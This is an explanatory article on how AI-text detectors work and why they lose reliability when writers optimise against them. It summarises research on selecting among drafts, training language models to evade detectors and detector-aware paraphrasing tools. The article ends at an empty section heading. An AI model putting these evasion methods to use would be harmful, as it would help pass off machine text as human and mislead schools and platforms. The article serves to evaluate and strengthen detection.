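# Keeping AI-text detection reliable: optimisation against detection signals and the combination of independent checks

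## What AI-text detectors measure and how their errors are counted

AI-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Universities run detectors on student essays, online platforms on posts, and some employers on job applications. The detector usually receives the text alone, without the prompt behind it or any record of how the writer worked. It therefore has to rely on signals, which are measurable properties of a text or its origin that differ on average between human and AI writing. A check is any procedure that turns a signal into evidence about a text, whether it involves a program, a watermark test or a human reader.

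Human and AI writing differ only on average in the signals that detectors measure in text. Because the two overlap, every detector of this kind makes some mistakes, and a writer who knows the signal can cause more by adjusting the text to it. How serious this is depends on what the detector measures and how its mistakes are counted.

### Perplexity

Most text-based detection starts from how predictable a text is to a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection with commercial models, gives an example in which the probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with other words sharing the rest. A model writes by picking a word from such a list,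 adding it to the text and repeating. A detector runs its own model over a finished text and records the probability that the model gives to each word that actually appears.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, which for a page of prose has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is easier to handle. A word's log-probability is zero if the model gives it a probability of 1, and becomes more negative the less likely the word is.

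Perplexity averages these values over the N words of a text, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

Suppose the four words of a text have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −2.079, which add up to about −4.85. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives an average surprise of 1.21. The perplexity is exp(1.21), or about 3.4, which means the text is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. If the last word had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be about 11, so a single unlikely word can greatly change the perplexity of a short text.

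The simplest detector computes a text's perplexity and flags the text as AI-written if the result is below a chosen threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the most common "zero-shot" method, meaning one that needs no training on labelled examples. It works to a degree because language models tend to pick probable words, while people choose words for what they want to say.

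### Where raw perplexity goes wrong

Raw perplexity produces both false positives and false negatives, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. False positives occur because human prose can be very predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the average surprise (the logarithm of perplexity) of Czech texts. In its main corpus, mostly news and magazines, human texts averaged 3.30 and GPT-4o texts averaged 2.14. Assuming normal distributions with the reported spreads, a threshold halfway between the two, at 2.72, would catch about 98% of the AI texts and wrongly flag under 2% of the human ones. But thesis abstracts published in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, averaged 2.34, and the same threshold would flag roughly 85% of them. Academic abstracts follow strict conventions, which makes them easy to predict.

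Much-copied text has the same problem for a different reason. According to a research guide from Gonzaga University, detectors have flagged portions of the Bible and the US Constitution. *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (Ars Technica, 2023) also discusses the Constitution case. Models are trained on large collections of human writing in which such passages recur many times, so they assign high probabilities to the wording.

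Second-language writers are the best-known victims of false flags. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the others. This fits the explanation that a limited vocabulary makes text predictable.

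That result is now partly out of date. When Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector on the same essays, it flagged 23% of them, which is still far too many. But its scores showed almost no relation to perplexity, so something else must have caused the flags. The effect also depends on the language. In Czech, essays by non-native speakers were slightly less predictable than those by native pupils, probably because mistakes in a heavily inflected language produce improbable word forms.

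Machine text can also have high perplexity and pass as human when the prompt is unusual. If somebody asks a model for a story about a lighthouse keeper who teaches geometry to crabs, the words of the story are quite probable given that request. The detector's model scores the story without the request, so it assigns those words a low probability. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) reports that the developers call this the "Capybara Problem".

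### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A weakness of a raw threshold is that it does not compare how predictable the text is with how predictable it could have been, given its subject. Several detectors try to add this comparison.

DetectGPT tests whether a model wrote a text by making small changes to it and comparing probabilities. It masks random two-word stretches until it has covered about 15% of the words, then has a second model fill the gaps. It does this about a hundred times, producing a slightly different version each time. It then computes the log-probability of the original and of each version, and subtracts the versions' average from the original's value. Mitchell and colleagues expected text from a model to sit near a local peak of that model's probabilities, so that almost any rewording would make it less likely. Human text sits on no such peak, so rewording can make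 it more or less likely. A large positive difference therefore suggests that a model wrote the text. The basic method needs probabilities from the suspected model, though a substitute model can be used with some loss of accuracy.

A hundred rewrites, each needing its own scoring run, make DetectGPT slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of the cost by leaving the text as it is and varying one word at a time. At each position their method draws alternative words from a model's list, always with the original text as the context, so a single pass through the scoring model is enough to rate all of them. The score is

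(log-probability of the text − average for the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives.

Text from the generators of 2023 scored around 3, and human text scored close to 0. Unlike plain perplexity, this score subtracts how probable the alternative words were. Where many words would have been plausible, each alternative is also improbable, so hard-to-predict words alone don't make a passage look human.

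Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares two quantities using a pair of closely related models, usually Falcon-7B and a version of it that follows instructions. The first quantity, surprise, measures how unlikely the text's actual words are, on average, under one model. The second, cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely one model's predictions at each position are, on average, under the other. Binoculars divides the first by the second. With invented numbers, an ordinary machine text might have a surprise of 2.0 and a cross-perplexity of 2.5, a ratio of 0.8. If an odd prompt produces a story about crabs, both values might rise, say to 4.0 and 5.0, but the ratio stays at 0.8. In human texts the two values tend to be about equal, and the median ratio was around 1.0 in Shportko and Verbitsky's tests.

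### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of applying a preset formula. Developers collect texts of known authorship, label each one "human" or "AI", and adjust a program until its outputs match the labels. Some classifiers use a neural network that takes the text itself as input, while others use a list of countable features. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla built both kinds in *Detecting the Machine* (2026). Their feature-based kind used more than sixty features, including punctuation, readability, stock phrases and how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence.

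A classifier learns whatever separates the human examples from the AI ones, which may have nothing to do with authorship. AI answers in such collections tend to be longer than human ones, so a program could score well by counting words. Baidya and colleagues prevented this by pairing each human answer with an AI answer of similar length. Even so, their classifiers did much better on familiar material. One based on RoBERTa correctly classified 97% of answers from the collection it was trained on, which contained ChatGPT's answers, but only 80% from a second collection with answers from another model.

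In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on two public collections and identified the features that drove their decisions. The important features differed markedly between the collections. One classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 96.9 to 67.2 out of 100 when they moved it from one collection to the other. Some of that fall occurred because the collections also differ in difficulty.

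Classifiers do more than measure perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues found only a very weak relation between the outputs of three kinds of classifier and the average surprise of the texts. Predictable human prose was still flagged, though. A simple word-count classifier that they trained, using human writing mainly from newspapers and magazines, flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, while the commercial product flagged 4% of a sample.

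All these methods look for unintended traces of a model, whereas a watermark is a pattern that the operator deliberately adds to the model's word choices and can test for with a secret key.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Nearly every detector gives a text a score and flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold (or below it for perplexity, since low values suggest a machine wrote the text). The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the true positive rate is the share of AI texts that it flags. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 human texts and 740 of 1,000 AI texts, its false positive rate is 1% and its true positive rate is 74%. A threshold that flags more texts raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

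Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, the area under the curve of true positive rate plotted against false positive rate (AUROC). *WaveDetect* (2026) explains that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two kinds of text perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

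AUROC is a fair summary of how well a detector ranks texts, but it can be a poor guide to how many AI texts the detector will catch when false accusations have to be rare. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 human texts are so formulaic that they score higher than every AI text, while the other 950 score lower than every AI text. A random AI text then scores higher than a random human text 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, however, the detector can flag at most 10 of the 50 formulaic texts. This requires a threshold above every AI text's score, so the detector catches no AI texts.

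Real detectors show milder versions of this. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on English text from eleven generators. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors on text from other generators, in four languages, including some text that a model had only polished. Four detectors appear in both studies, namely Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and log-rank. RADAR is a classifier trained against a rewording program. Log-rank is a measure related to perplexity that uses each word's position in the model's list of likely words. The results below from Shill and Nandi are for unaltered text.

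| Detector | AUROC, Shill and Nandi | AI texts caught at 1% false positives | AUROC, Tufts and colleagues | AI texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.874 | 24% | 0.601 | 5% |
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 74% | 0.849 | 58% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 69% | 0.841 | 49% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 23% | 0.776 | 9% |

RADAR had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors in Shill and Nandi's test, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only a third as many AI texts as Binoculars. Log-rank had almost the same AUROC in both studies, yet caught less than half as many texts in one as in the other. Tufts and colleagues found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task caught fewer than 20% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. They explain that, across their results, AUROC followed the true positive rate most closely at false positive rates between 40% and 60%, which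 are too high for any school or publisher to use.

A detector's overall score also depends heavily on which models generated the test texts, and it hides differences between those models. In Shill and Nandi's test, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. For one configuration of MPT, an older open model, its AUROC was 0.430, which is worse than guessing.

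A detector's threshold is an estimate based on a particular set of texts, and it can be wrong for others. Baidya and colleagues trained a DeBERTa-based classifier on one collection and tested it on another. It still ranked texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.876, but its scores for human texts had risen to an average of 0.85, and any score over 0.5 counted as AI. Its accuracy was 57% on a test where random guessing would get 50%. A change in text length can also shift scores. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary human documents, the detector RADAR flagged 61% of human texts that Shill and Nandi had cut to 50 words.

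Shill and Nandi split the human documents in half, set each detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of the first half exceeded, and computed all results on the second half. The false positive rate on the second half, pooled over the nine detectors, was 1.1%, close to the target. This is sound practice, but with 1,440 human documents in all, each threshold depends on the seven or so highest-scoring texts in the first half. Establishing a false positive rate of one in a thousand requires far more human writing, and that writing has to resemble the text the detector will be used on.

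## Why a known signal loses reliability when writers optimise against it

Developers usually measure a detector's error rates on texts written without regard to the detector. Writers who know what it measures can optimise against it by choosing, rewriting or generating text to get a lower score. This works because they can change a text's score without changing its authorship.

### A correlate of authorship

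Perplexity correlates with machine authorship, but genre, vocabulary and careful editing also affect how predictable a text is. Anyone who changes one of these can change the score.

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) made minimal grammar corrections to essays by non-native English writers, leaving the content alone and the length roughly the same. The corrections raised a detector's estimated probability of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21, although the authorship had not changed. Edits to already clean newspaper prose hardly moved the score, so the detector was responding to the gain in predictability rather than to editing itself. When Smirnov instead made AI text less predictable, 86 of 100 samples that the detector had previously caught passed as human.

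Smirnov's evidence suggests that, on text from unfamiliar generators, a trained classifier relies largely on typicality, meaning how predictable a text is according to the classifier's own internal representation, rather than on authorship itself. When Smirnov matched AI and human texts on typicality, the classifier's AUROC on generators absent from its training data fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to chance. Matching on perplexity from a separate model made little difference (0.83), which fits the very weak relation that Al Ali and colleagues found between classifier outputs and perplexity. On news articles like those in its training data, the classifier kept an AUROC of 0.99, so it had learned something beyond typicality there, but this did not carry over to new generators.

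### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity is likely to break down when policymakers start using it as a means of control. In its broader, popular form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

A statistical regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, as Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* The perplexity gap between human and AI text is real in this sense, but researchers first measured it in texts whose authors had nothing to gain by closing it.

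A simple formula shows what goes wrong:

score = 3 × A + e

A is 1 if a model wrote the text and 0 if a person did, and 3 is an invented figure for the average difference in score between the two. The term e covers everything else that affects the score, including topic, length and chance variation in word choice. A detector's measured true positive rate holds in use only if e varies among the AI texts there as it did among those in the test. Someone who uses a model cannot change A without writing the text themselves, but they can change e.

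In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term metric manipulation for changing a measure directly without affecting what it is supposed to track. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores, which makes the scores useless as evidence of learning. They call the effect adversarial when the person who changes the measure has different aims from the person who relies on it, as in AI-text detection.

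In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure too far does not advance the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Similarly, a detector becomes useless if optimised AI texts score the same as human ones, and misleading if they score as more human than the texts people write.

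### Choosing among ten drafts

Writers can optimise against a detector without rewriting any text. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for human texts and mean 3 for AI texts, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. To hold the false positive rate at 1%, the operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a true positive rate of about 75%. The detector's AUROC is 0.98.

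Now suppose that a writer has a model produce ten drafts and keeps the least machine-like one. The detector catches this writer only if all ten drafts exceed the threshold. If the drafts' scores are independent, the chance of that is 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

The true positive rate has fallen from 75% to about 5.6%. With two drafts it would be 56%, and with five 24%.

The model writes all ten drafts as it normally would, and the writer chooses among them only by their scores. Because all ten are AI-written (A = 1), the differences between their scores carry no information about authorship and are only noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise.

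The AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.90, which understates how much weaker a flag has become as evidence of AI writing. Before, an AI text was 75 times as likely as a human text to be flagged, and now it is 5.6 times as likely. The false positive rate is still 1%, because the human texts have not changed. To catch 75% of the selected texts, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1, and the detector would then wrongly flag about 14% of human texts.

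The example assumes that the writer can see the detector's score (or a similar one) and can get ten independent drafts. Both assumptions favour the writer. Drafts written to the same request share a topic and a format, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If half the variance in AI scores came from the request and half from the individual draft, the detector would still catch about 31% of the selected texts. Real drafts show this dependence. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) reports that picking from up to ten drafts, written by a model already trained against a detector, raised the share of texts judged human from 30% to 80%. Independent drafts would have raised it to 97%.

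With an unmodified model, the same selection got only one text in 66 past their detector. Selection works only if some drafts score near or below the threshold, and that model seldom produced any. In the worked example, raising the AI mean from 3 to 6 would also make such drafts rare, and the detector would still catch 99.9% of writers who chose among ten drafts. A signal with a wide margin therefore remains reliable against selection. Training is a greater threat because it can move the whole distribution of scores.

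### Training a model against a detector

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this loss of reliability. It tested whether training could make a model's text harder to detect without making the text worse, and whether a model trained against one detector would also evade others.

The main experiments used Llama-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model continued the opening words of web documents for about 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words, and the documents' real continuations served as the human texts. A detector scored the model's output, and training pushed the model towards text that the detector rated as more human.

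They did this with six openly available detectors. Two were RoBERTa classifiers, one larger and one smaller, that OpenAI had trained in 2019 to recognise text from its model GPT-2. A third used the text's average log-probability, the raw perplexity signal, and a fourth used its log-rank. The last two were DetectGPT and DetectLLM, which works much like DetectGPT but can use log-rank. The four detectors that need a model's probabilities took them from the original Llama-2. This favoured the detectors, since an operator seldom knows which model produced a text.

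Without some limit, training of this kind can drift towards any text that happens to score well, readable or not. Nicks and colleagues therefore penalised the model for moving away from its original self. Training maximised

average human-likeness score − β × KL divergence from the original model.

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities that two models assign to texts differ. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a text to the original model's, averaged over many texts that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

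They also limited how much training could damage the model. A damaged model is worse at predicting ordinary human writing, so they measured each model's perplexity on web text, which was 8.7 at the start, and allowed it to rise by no more than 1. (Perplexity is used here to measure damage to the model, not as a detection signal.) For each target detector, they trained three models and reported the one that evaded the detector best within this limit.

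Each row of the table is one of the resulting models, and the first column names the detector that model was trained against. The other columns give each detector's AUROC on that model's texts.

| Target in training | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log-probability | Log-rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
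| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Log-rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Training a language model to evade the log-probability detector lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, so it tended to rank the model's texts as more human than texts written by people. The AUROC of log-rank, which relies on nearly the same information, fell from 0.75 to 0.42, while that of RoBERTa-large went from 0.84 to 0.86. The training had made the model's words less predictable but had not removed whatever features RoBERTa-large uses.

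Training a model to evade one detector tended to weaken other detectors that work in a similar way. Training against DetectGPT lowered DetectLLM's performance from 0.82 to 0.54, and training against either RoBERTa classifier also lowered the other's. Training against the RoBERTa classifiers or log-rank had almost no effect on DetectGPT and DetectLLM.

Similarity does not explain the whole table, though. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered the log-probability detector's score from 0.69 to 0.61, while training against log-probability left RoBERTa-large's score unchanged, so transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. The model trained against log-rank also evaded RoBERTa-large better than the model trained against RoBERTa-large itself (0.58 against 0.63). This may be because it had moved further from the original model. Its perplexity on web text was 9.7, the maximum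 allowed, compared with 9.0 for the model trained against RoBERTa-large. Each row describes a single model, so small differences are weak evidence.

Nicks and colleagues conclude more generally that training against a detector that is hard to beat makes it easier to evade other detectors. They suggest that such a detector uses features that any accurate detector would share. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it includes only five cases among the open detectors, after they excluded DetectGPT as an outlier. Later work also found that defeating one signal does not always defeat another. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports that rewriting that disrupted a text's original style still did not get it past zero-shot detectors.

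Results varied across four commercial detectors. Originality, by far the most accurate before training, fell from an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.62 when it was the target. It also fell to 0.69 when the target was RoBERTa-large, so limiting access to a commercial product does not fully protect it. The researchers point out that Originality uses a similar classifier. Winston's AUROC fell from 0.53 to 0.20, while Sapling's stayed close to 0.75. GPTZero's was 0.57 before and after training, barely better than guessing on such short passages.

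A separate test on creative writing is more informative for anyone who has to keep false accusations rare. At a 1% false positive rate, Originality caught 89% of stories by an unmodified chat model, 32% after one round of training and 23% after a second. Its AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.94 to 0.85 and then to 0.71.

Longer texts did little to restore reliability. Doubling the length to about 250 tokens raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 for the unmodified Llama-2, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 after the model was trained to evade that detector. Evasion also carried over to other kinds of text. On essays by a chat version of Llama-2, RoBERTa-large's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.43 after the model was trained on general requests rather than essays specifically. Training on essays lowered it to 0.26.

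These detectors and the 7B model are old. The RoBERTa classifiers date from 2019 and were trained on text from a model that nobody now uses for essays. Llama-2 came out in 2023, and the commercial detectors were the versions on sale that year. The figures should not be used as estimates for any current product, but the method needs only a detector's score, which current detectors still produce. Nicks and colleagues conclude that robust detection may be unsolvable in practice because anyone can train against each new detector. This conclusion goes further than their results, in which no model brought all six open detectors down to chance.

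### Over-optimisation

The penalty for moving away from the original model mattered because the detector's score is also a poor guide to what the evading writer wants, which is text that passes and is worth reading. The score can keep improving after the text has stopped making sense.

Nicks and colleagues trained three models against GPTZero with limits of different strength. As the limit loosened, GPTZero's AUROC fell from 0.16 to 0.14 and then 0.06, while the model's perplexity on web text rose from 9.5 to 10.0 and then 29.8. A sample from the model with the weakest limit begins as the abstract of a brain-imaging study and shifts within a sentence to British battalions at Singapore, which "fell foul of Zener Cards". The trend is more trustworthy than the individual AUROC values, because the same paper elsewhere gives an AUROC of 0.57 for a model with the same perplexity as one of these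 and does not explain the difference. Text also degraded when Tommasel and Rodriguez removed the limit from one of their models, which then produced repeated tokens.

This effect is called over-optimisation, and the standard account of it comes from research on reward models, which are programs that predict how much people will like a model's answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large reward model in place of human judgement, because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive. Smaller reward models were then trained to imitate the large one. As answers were optimised against a small model, its score kept climbing, but their true quality, as measured by the large model, rose at first and later fell.

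They fitted curves to this pattern. For picking the best of n answers, true quality changes by

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty in training). With invented values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, quality rises until d = 2, is back where it started at d = 4, and gets worse from there. For training by reinforcement learning, the last term has the logarithm of d in place of d, and the curve again rises and falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, which is the kind that Nicks and colleagues used. Research on the exact shape continues, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026),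 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the equation.

Choosing the best of n drafts seldom produces nonsense, because it moves the distribution of texts by a KL divergence of only log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. Every selected draft is still something the original model would write, however unusual its score. Training has no such limit and can lead a model to produce text unlike any the detector has seen. A detector trained on readable human and AI text has no sound basis for scoring gibberish. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this failure is an extremal effect, meaning that a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes.

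Over-optimising against a detector can produce text that a reader checking for sense would reject, which puts some limit on evasion. But a detector can lose much of its accuracy before the writing gets noticeably worse. When Nicks and colleagues trained a model against RoBERTa-large with a moderate penalty, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.62, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's text to the original's in 52% of comparisons. That share fell to 41% only with the weakest penalty, which brought the AUROC down to 0.28.

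Human judges compared 182 pairs of passages, each with one passage from the original Llama-2 and one from the model trained to evade the Originality detector. Two judges assessed each pair, and 61% of the judgements favoured the original, a real but modest loss of quality. The two judges disagreed on 40% of the pairs.

### Where the pressure comes from

Deliberately training a model against a detector is the strongest form of optimisation against a signal. It requires the ability to modify a model and obtain many scores from the detector. Few students or job applicants would do this themselves, but any number of them could use a single trained model. Nicks and colleagues considered two ways for a detector's owner to make such training harder. The owner could release the detector only to trusted users, but this would shut out many other legitimate users. Or the owner could report only "AI"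 or "human" instead of a score, which gives an attacker less information but also prevents a teacher from seeing whether a case was borderline.

Keeping a detector's score secret would not fully protect it. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained a newer Llama model to favour human-written news articles over its own, without using any detector. The share of its articles that the detector RADAR caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 93% to 62%.

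Selecting among drafts requires much less of the writer, who needs access to a score but no technical skill. Some writers do it with no intention to deceive. A student who wrote every word of an essay may run it through a free detector and revise until it passes, only because they fear a false accusation. Selection can also occur when no writer looks at a score. If a platform removes posts that score above some threshold and spammers keep using whatever survives, the remaining posts will increasingly be ones the detector misses.

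The mildest pressure comes from ordinary users who avoid habits they have heard are typical of AI. They have no detector scores and often rely on hearsay. TechRadar's *Blade Runners of LinkedIn are hunting for replicants* describes editors and marketers who replace em dashes with commas or full stops so that nobody thinks they used ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that words such as "delve" became much more common in research papers up to 2024 and then declined. It acknowledges that newer models may have stopped producing these words, while *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) suggests that some researchers avoid them on purpose.

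Avoidance of this kind changes human writing as well as AI writing, and the two changes affect a signal differently. Suppose a habit appears in 40% of AI texts and 10% of human texts, so that an AI text is four times as likely to contain it. If people who use AI remove it from half of those AI texts, the figures become 20% and 10%, and the ratio drops to two. If people who write for themselves then halve their use too, to 5%, the ratio returns to four. The habit is then as strong evidence of AI writing as it was at first, but it appears in only 20% of AI texts. The human writers still flagged for it are mostly those who never heard that it was suspect or saw no reason to change how they write.

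## Testing a detector against deliberate rewriting and ordinary editing

Error rates on untouched text are a poor guide to how a detector will perform once writers optimise against it. A realistic test also needs AI text reworked to pass as human and human text changed for ordinary reasons, such as proofreading or translation.

The tester first states what an opponent trying to get AI text past the detector can see, then checks that the rewritten texts have kept their meaning. Next, the tester sets the detection threshold using human text and reports the true positive rate at that threshold. The tester then repeats the measurement with detectors that the opponent did not train on.

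### What the opponent can see

Some opponents have no information about the detector and rewrite a text only once, by hand or with a program, before submitting it. Many use commercial rewriting tools sold as "humanizers". *DAMAGE* (2025) traces the boom in these tools to a 2023 Google Research study in which a paraphrasing program largely evaded detectors while preserving the text's meaning. A student who buys such a tool may never consult a detector, but the tool's developers have good reason to, so the rewriting can draw on knowledge of detectors that the student lacks.

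An opponent who sees only a verdict of "AI" or "human" can keep trying until a text passes. In the earlier example of a writer choosing among ten independent drafts, hiding the score would make no difference, because the writer needs one draft below the threshold and the verdict is enough to find it. A numerical score is more useful to someone revising a text gradually, because it shows whether a change has brought the text closer to passing even when the verdict stays the same.

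An opponent who has a copy of the detector can run it as often as they like, without paying for each attempt or alerting anyone. This applies to every openly published detector. For detectors available only through a website or a paid service, the number of attempts also matters, and the tester should report it.

### Whether the rewritten text keeps its meaning

A rewriting program could evade any detector by replacing an AI essay with unrelated text that scores as human. That text would be useless to anyone who needed the essay, so the test should not count it as a successful evasion.

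In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to require that rewrites stay close in meaning to the originals. Their method, DEPO, trains a model under this requirement to rewrite AI text so that a detector's score falls. In the main experiments, the opponent had access to the scores of MAGE, an openly available classifier.

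They measured closeness with BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. BERTScore matches every word in one text to the most similar word in the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and combines the average similarities from both directions. Identical texts score 1. DEPO's rewrites had to average at least 0.85.

| AI texts tested against MAGE | Average BERTScore | Passed as human at the default threshold | Passed as human at 1% false positives |
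|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.854 | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Optimised, no meaning limit | 0.798 | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Optimised within the limit (DEPO) | 0.857 | 72.5% | 95.7% |

At the default threshold, a tester who tried only plain paraphrase would have concluded that rewriting almost never defeats MAGE. Optimised rewriting succeeded 89.5% of the time without a check on meaning, and 72.5% of the time with the meaning preserved. The lower rate is the relevant one for an opponent who wants to keep the content.

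The threshold matters as much as the meaning limit. MAGE catches more AI text at its default threshold than at the 1% threshold, so the default must also flag more than 1% of human texts. The last column is the relevant one for anyone who needs false accusations to be rare. There, plain paraphrase already gets more than a quarter of AI texts past the detector, and the meaning limit lowers the opponent's success rate by less than four points. StealthRL, another trained rewriter in the same comparison, succeeded 2% of the time at the default threshold and 79% at the 1% threshold.

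DEPO's limit applies to the average similarity score, so individual rewrites can fall well short of it. If half the rewrites scored 0.95 and half 0.75, the average would still be 0.85. A rewrite can also score high despite a serious error, because changing one number or name leaves most of the words unchanged.

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked the output of 11 commercial rewriting tools for such errors. A program extracted numbers, dates, names and quoted passages from each source text and checked whether they appeared unchanged in the rewrite. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which were sample phrases or rhetorical questions that a writer could reword without making the text false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.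 The samples were small (20 documents per tool), and a minority of the flagged changes were false positives.

The program also missed some real changes. One rewrite turned advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program passed it because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. Automatic fact checks therefore need to be supplemented by people reading a sample of the rewrites.

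Rewriting tools that evade detection more often do not necessarily distort the text more. Across the 11 tools, Wang, Zhu and Chen found a correlation of −0.46 between keeping details and evading detection, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no relation. Two tools that seldom got past detectors altered details in about half of the documents. A tester should therefore count the rewrites that both pass and keep their content. If 80% of rewrites pass but only half of those are accurate, 40% of rewrites are useful to the opponent.

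### Fixing the threshold and reporting detection

The tester should set the threshold on representative human texts and keep it fixed for the altered ones. Shill and Nandi point out that an earlier benchmark, DetectRL, used a separate threshold for each kind of alteration. This hides any rise in false positives, because the threshold is reset to suit the altered texts. An operator cannot do the same without knowing which alterations a submitted text has been through.

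With the threshold fixed, the main result to report is the true positive rate. AUROC can move in the opposite direction. When Shill and Nandi ran AI texts through a standard paraphrasing program, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but the share of them it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 68%. All nine detectors they tested caught fewer paraphrased texts than original ones, although AUROC rose for five. Paraphrasing had made the AI texts' scores more uniform. Some texts that had scored below most human writing now scored above it, which raised AUROC, while others that had scored well above the threshold fell below it.

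The human and AI texts should also cover the same content, or a detector may score well by recognising the topic. Wang, Zhu and Chen took 92 passages of US federal agency prose and had language models restate each one in a stereotypical AI style. On these matched pairs, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.54 and caught 5% of the AI versions at a 5% false positive rate, the rate expected from guessing. Its AUROC was 0.37 on the passages restated by 2026 models. Restatements of human writing are an unusually hard case compared with texts that a model composes from scratch, but students and journalists do use models this way.

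### Detectors the opponent did not train on

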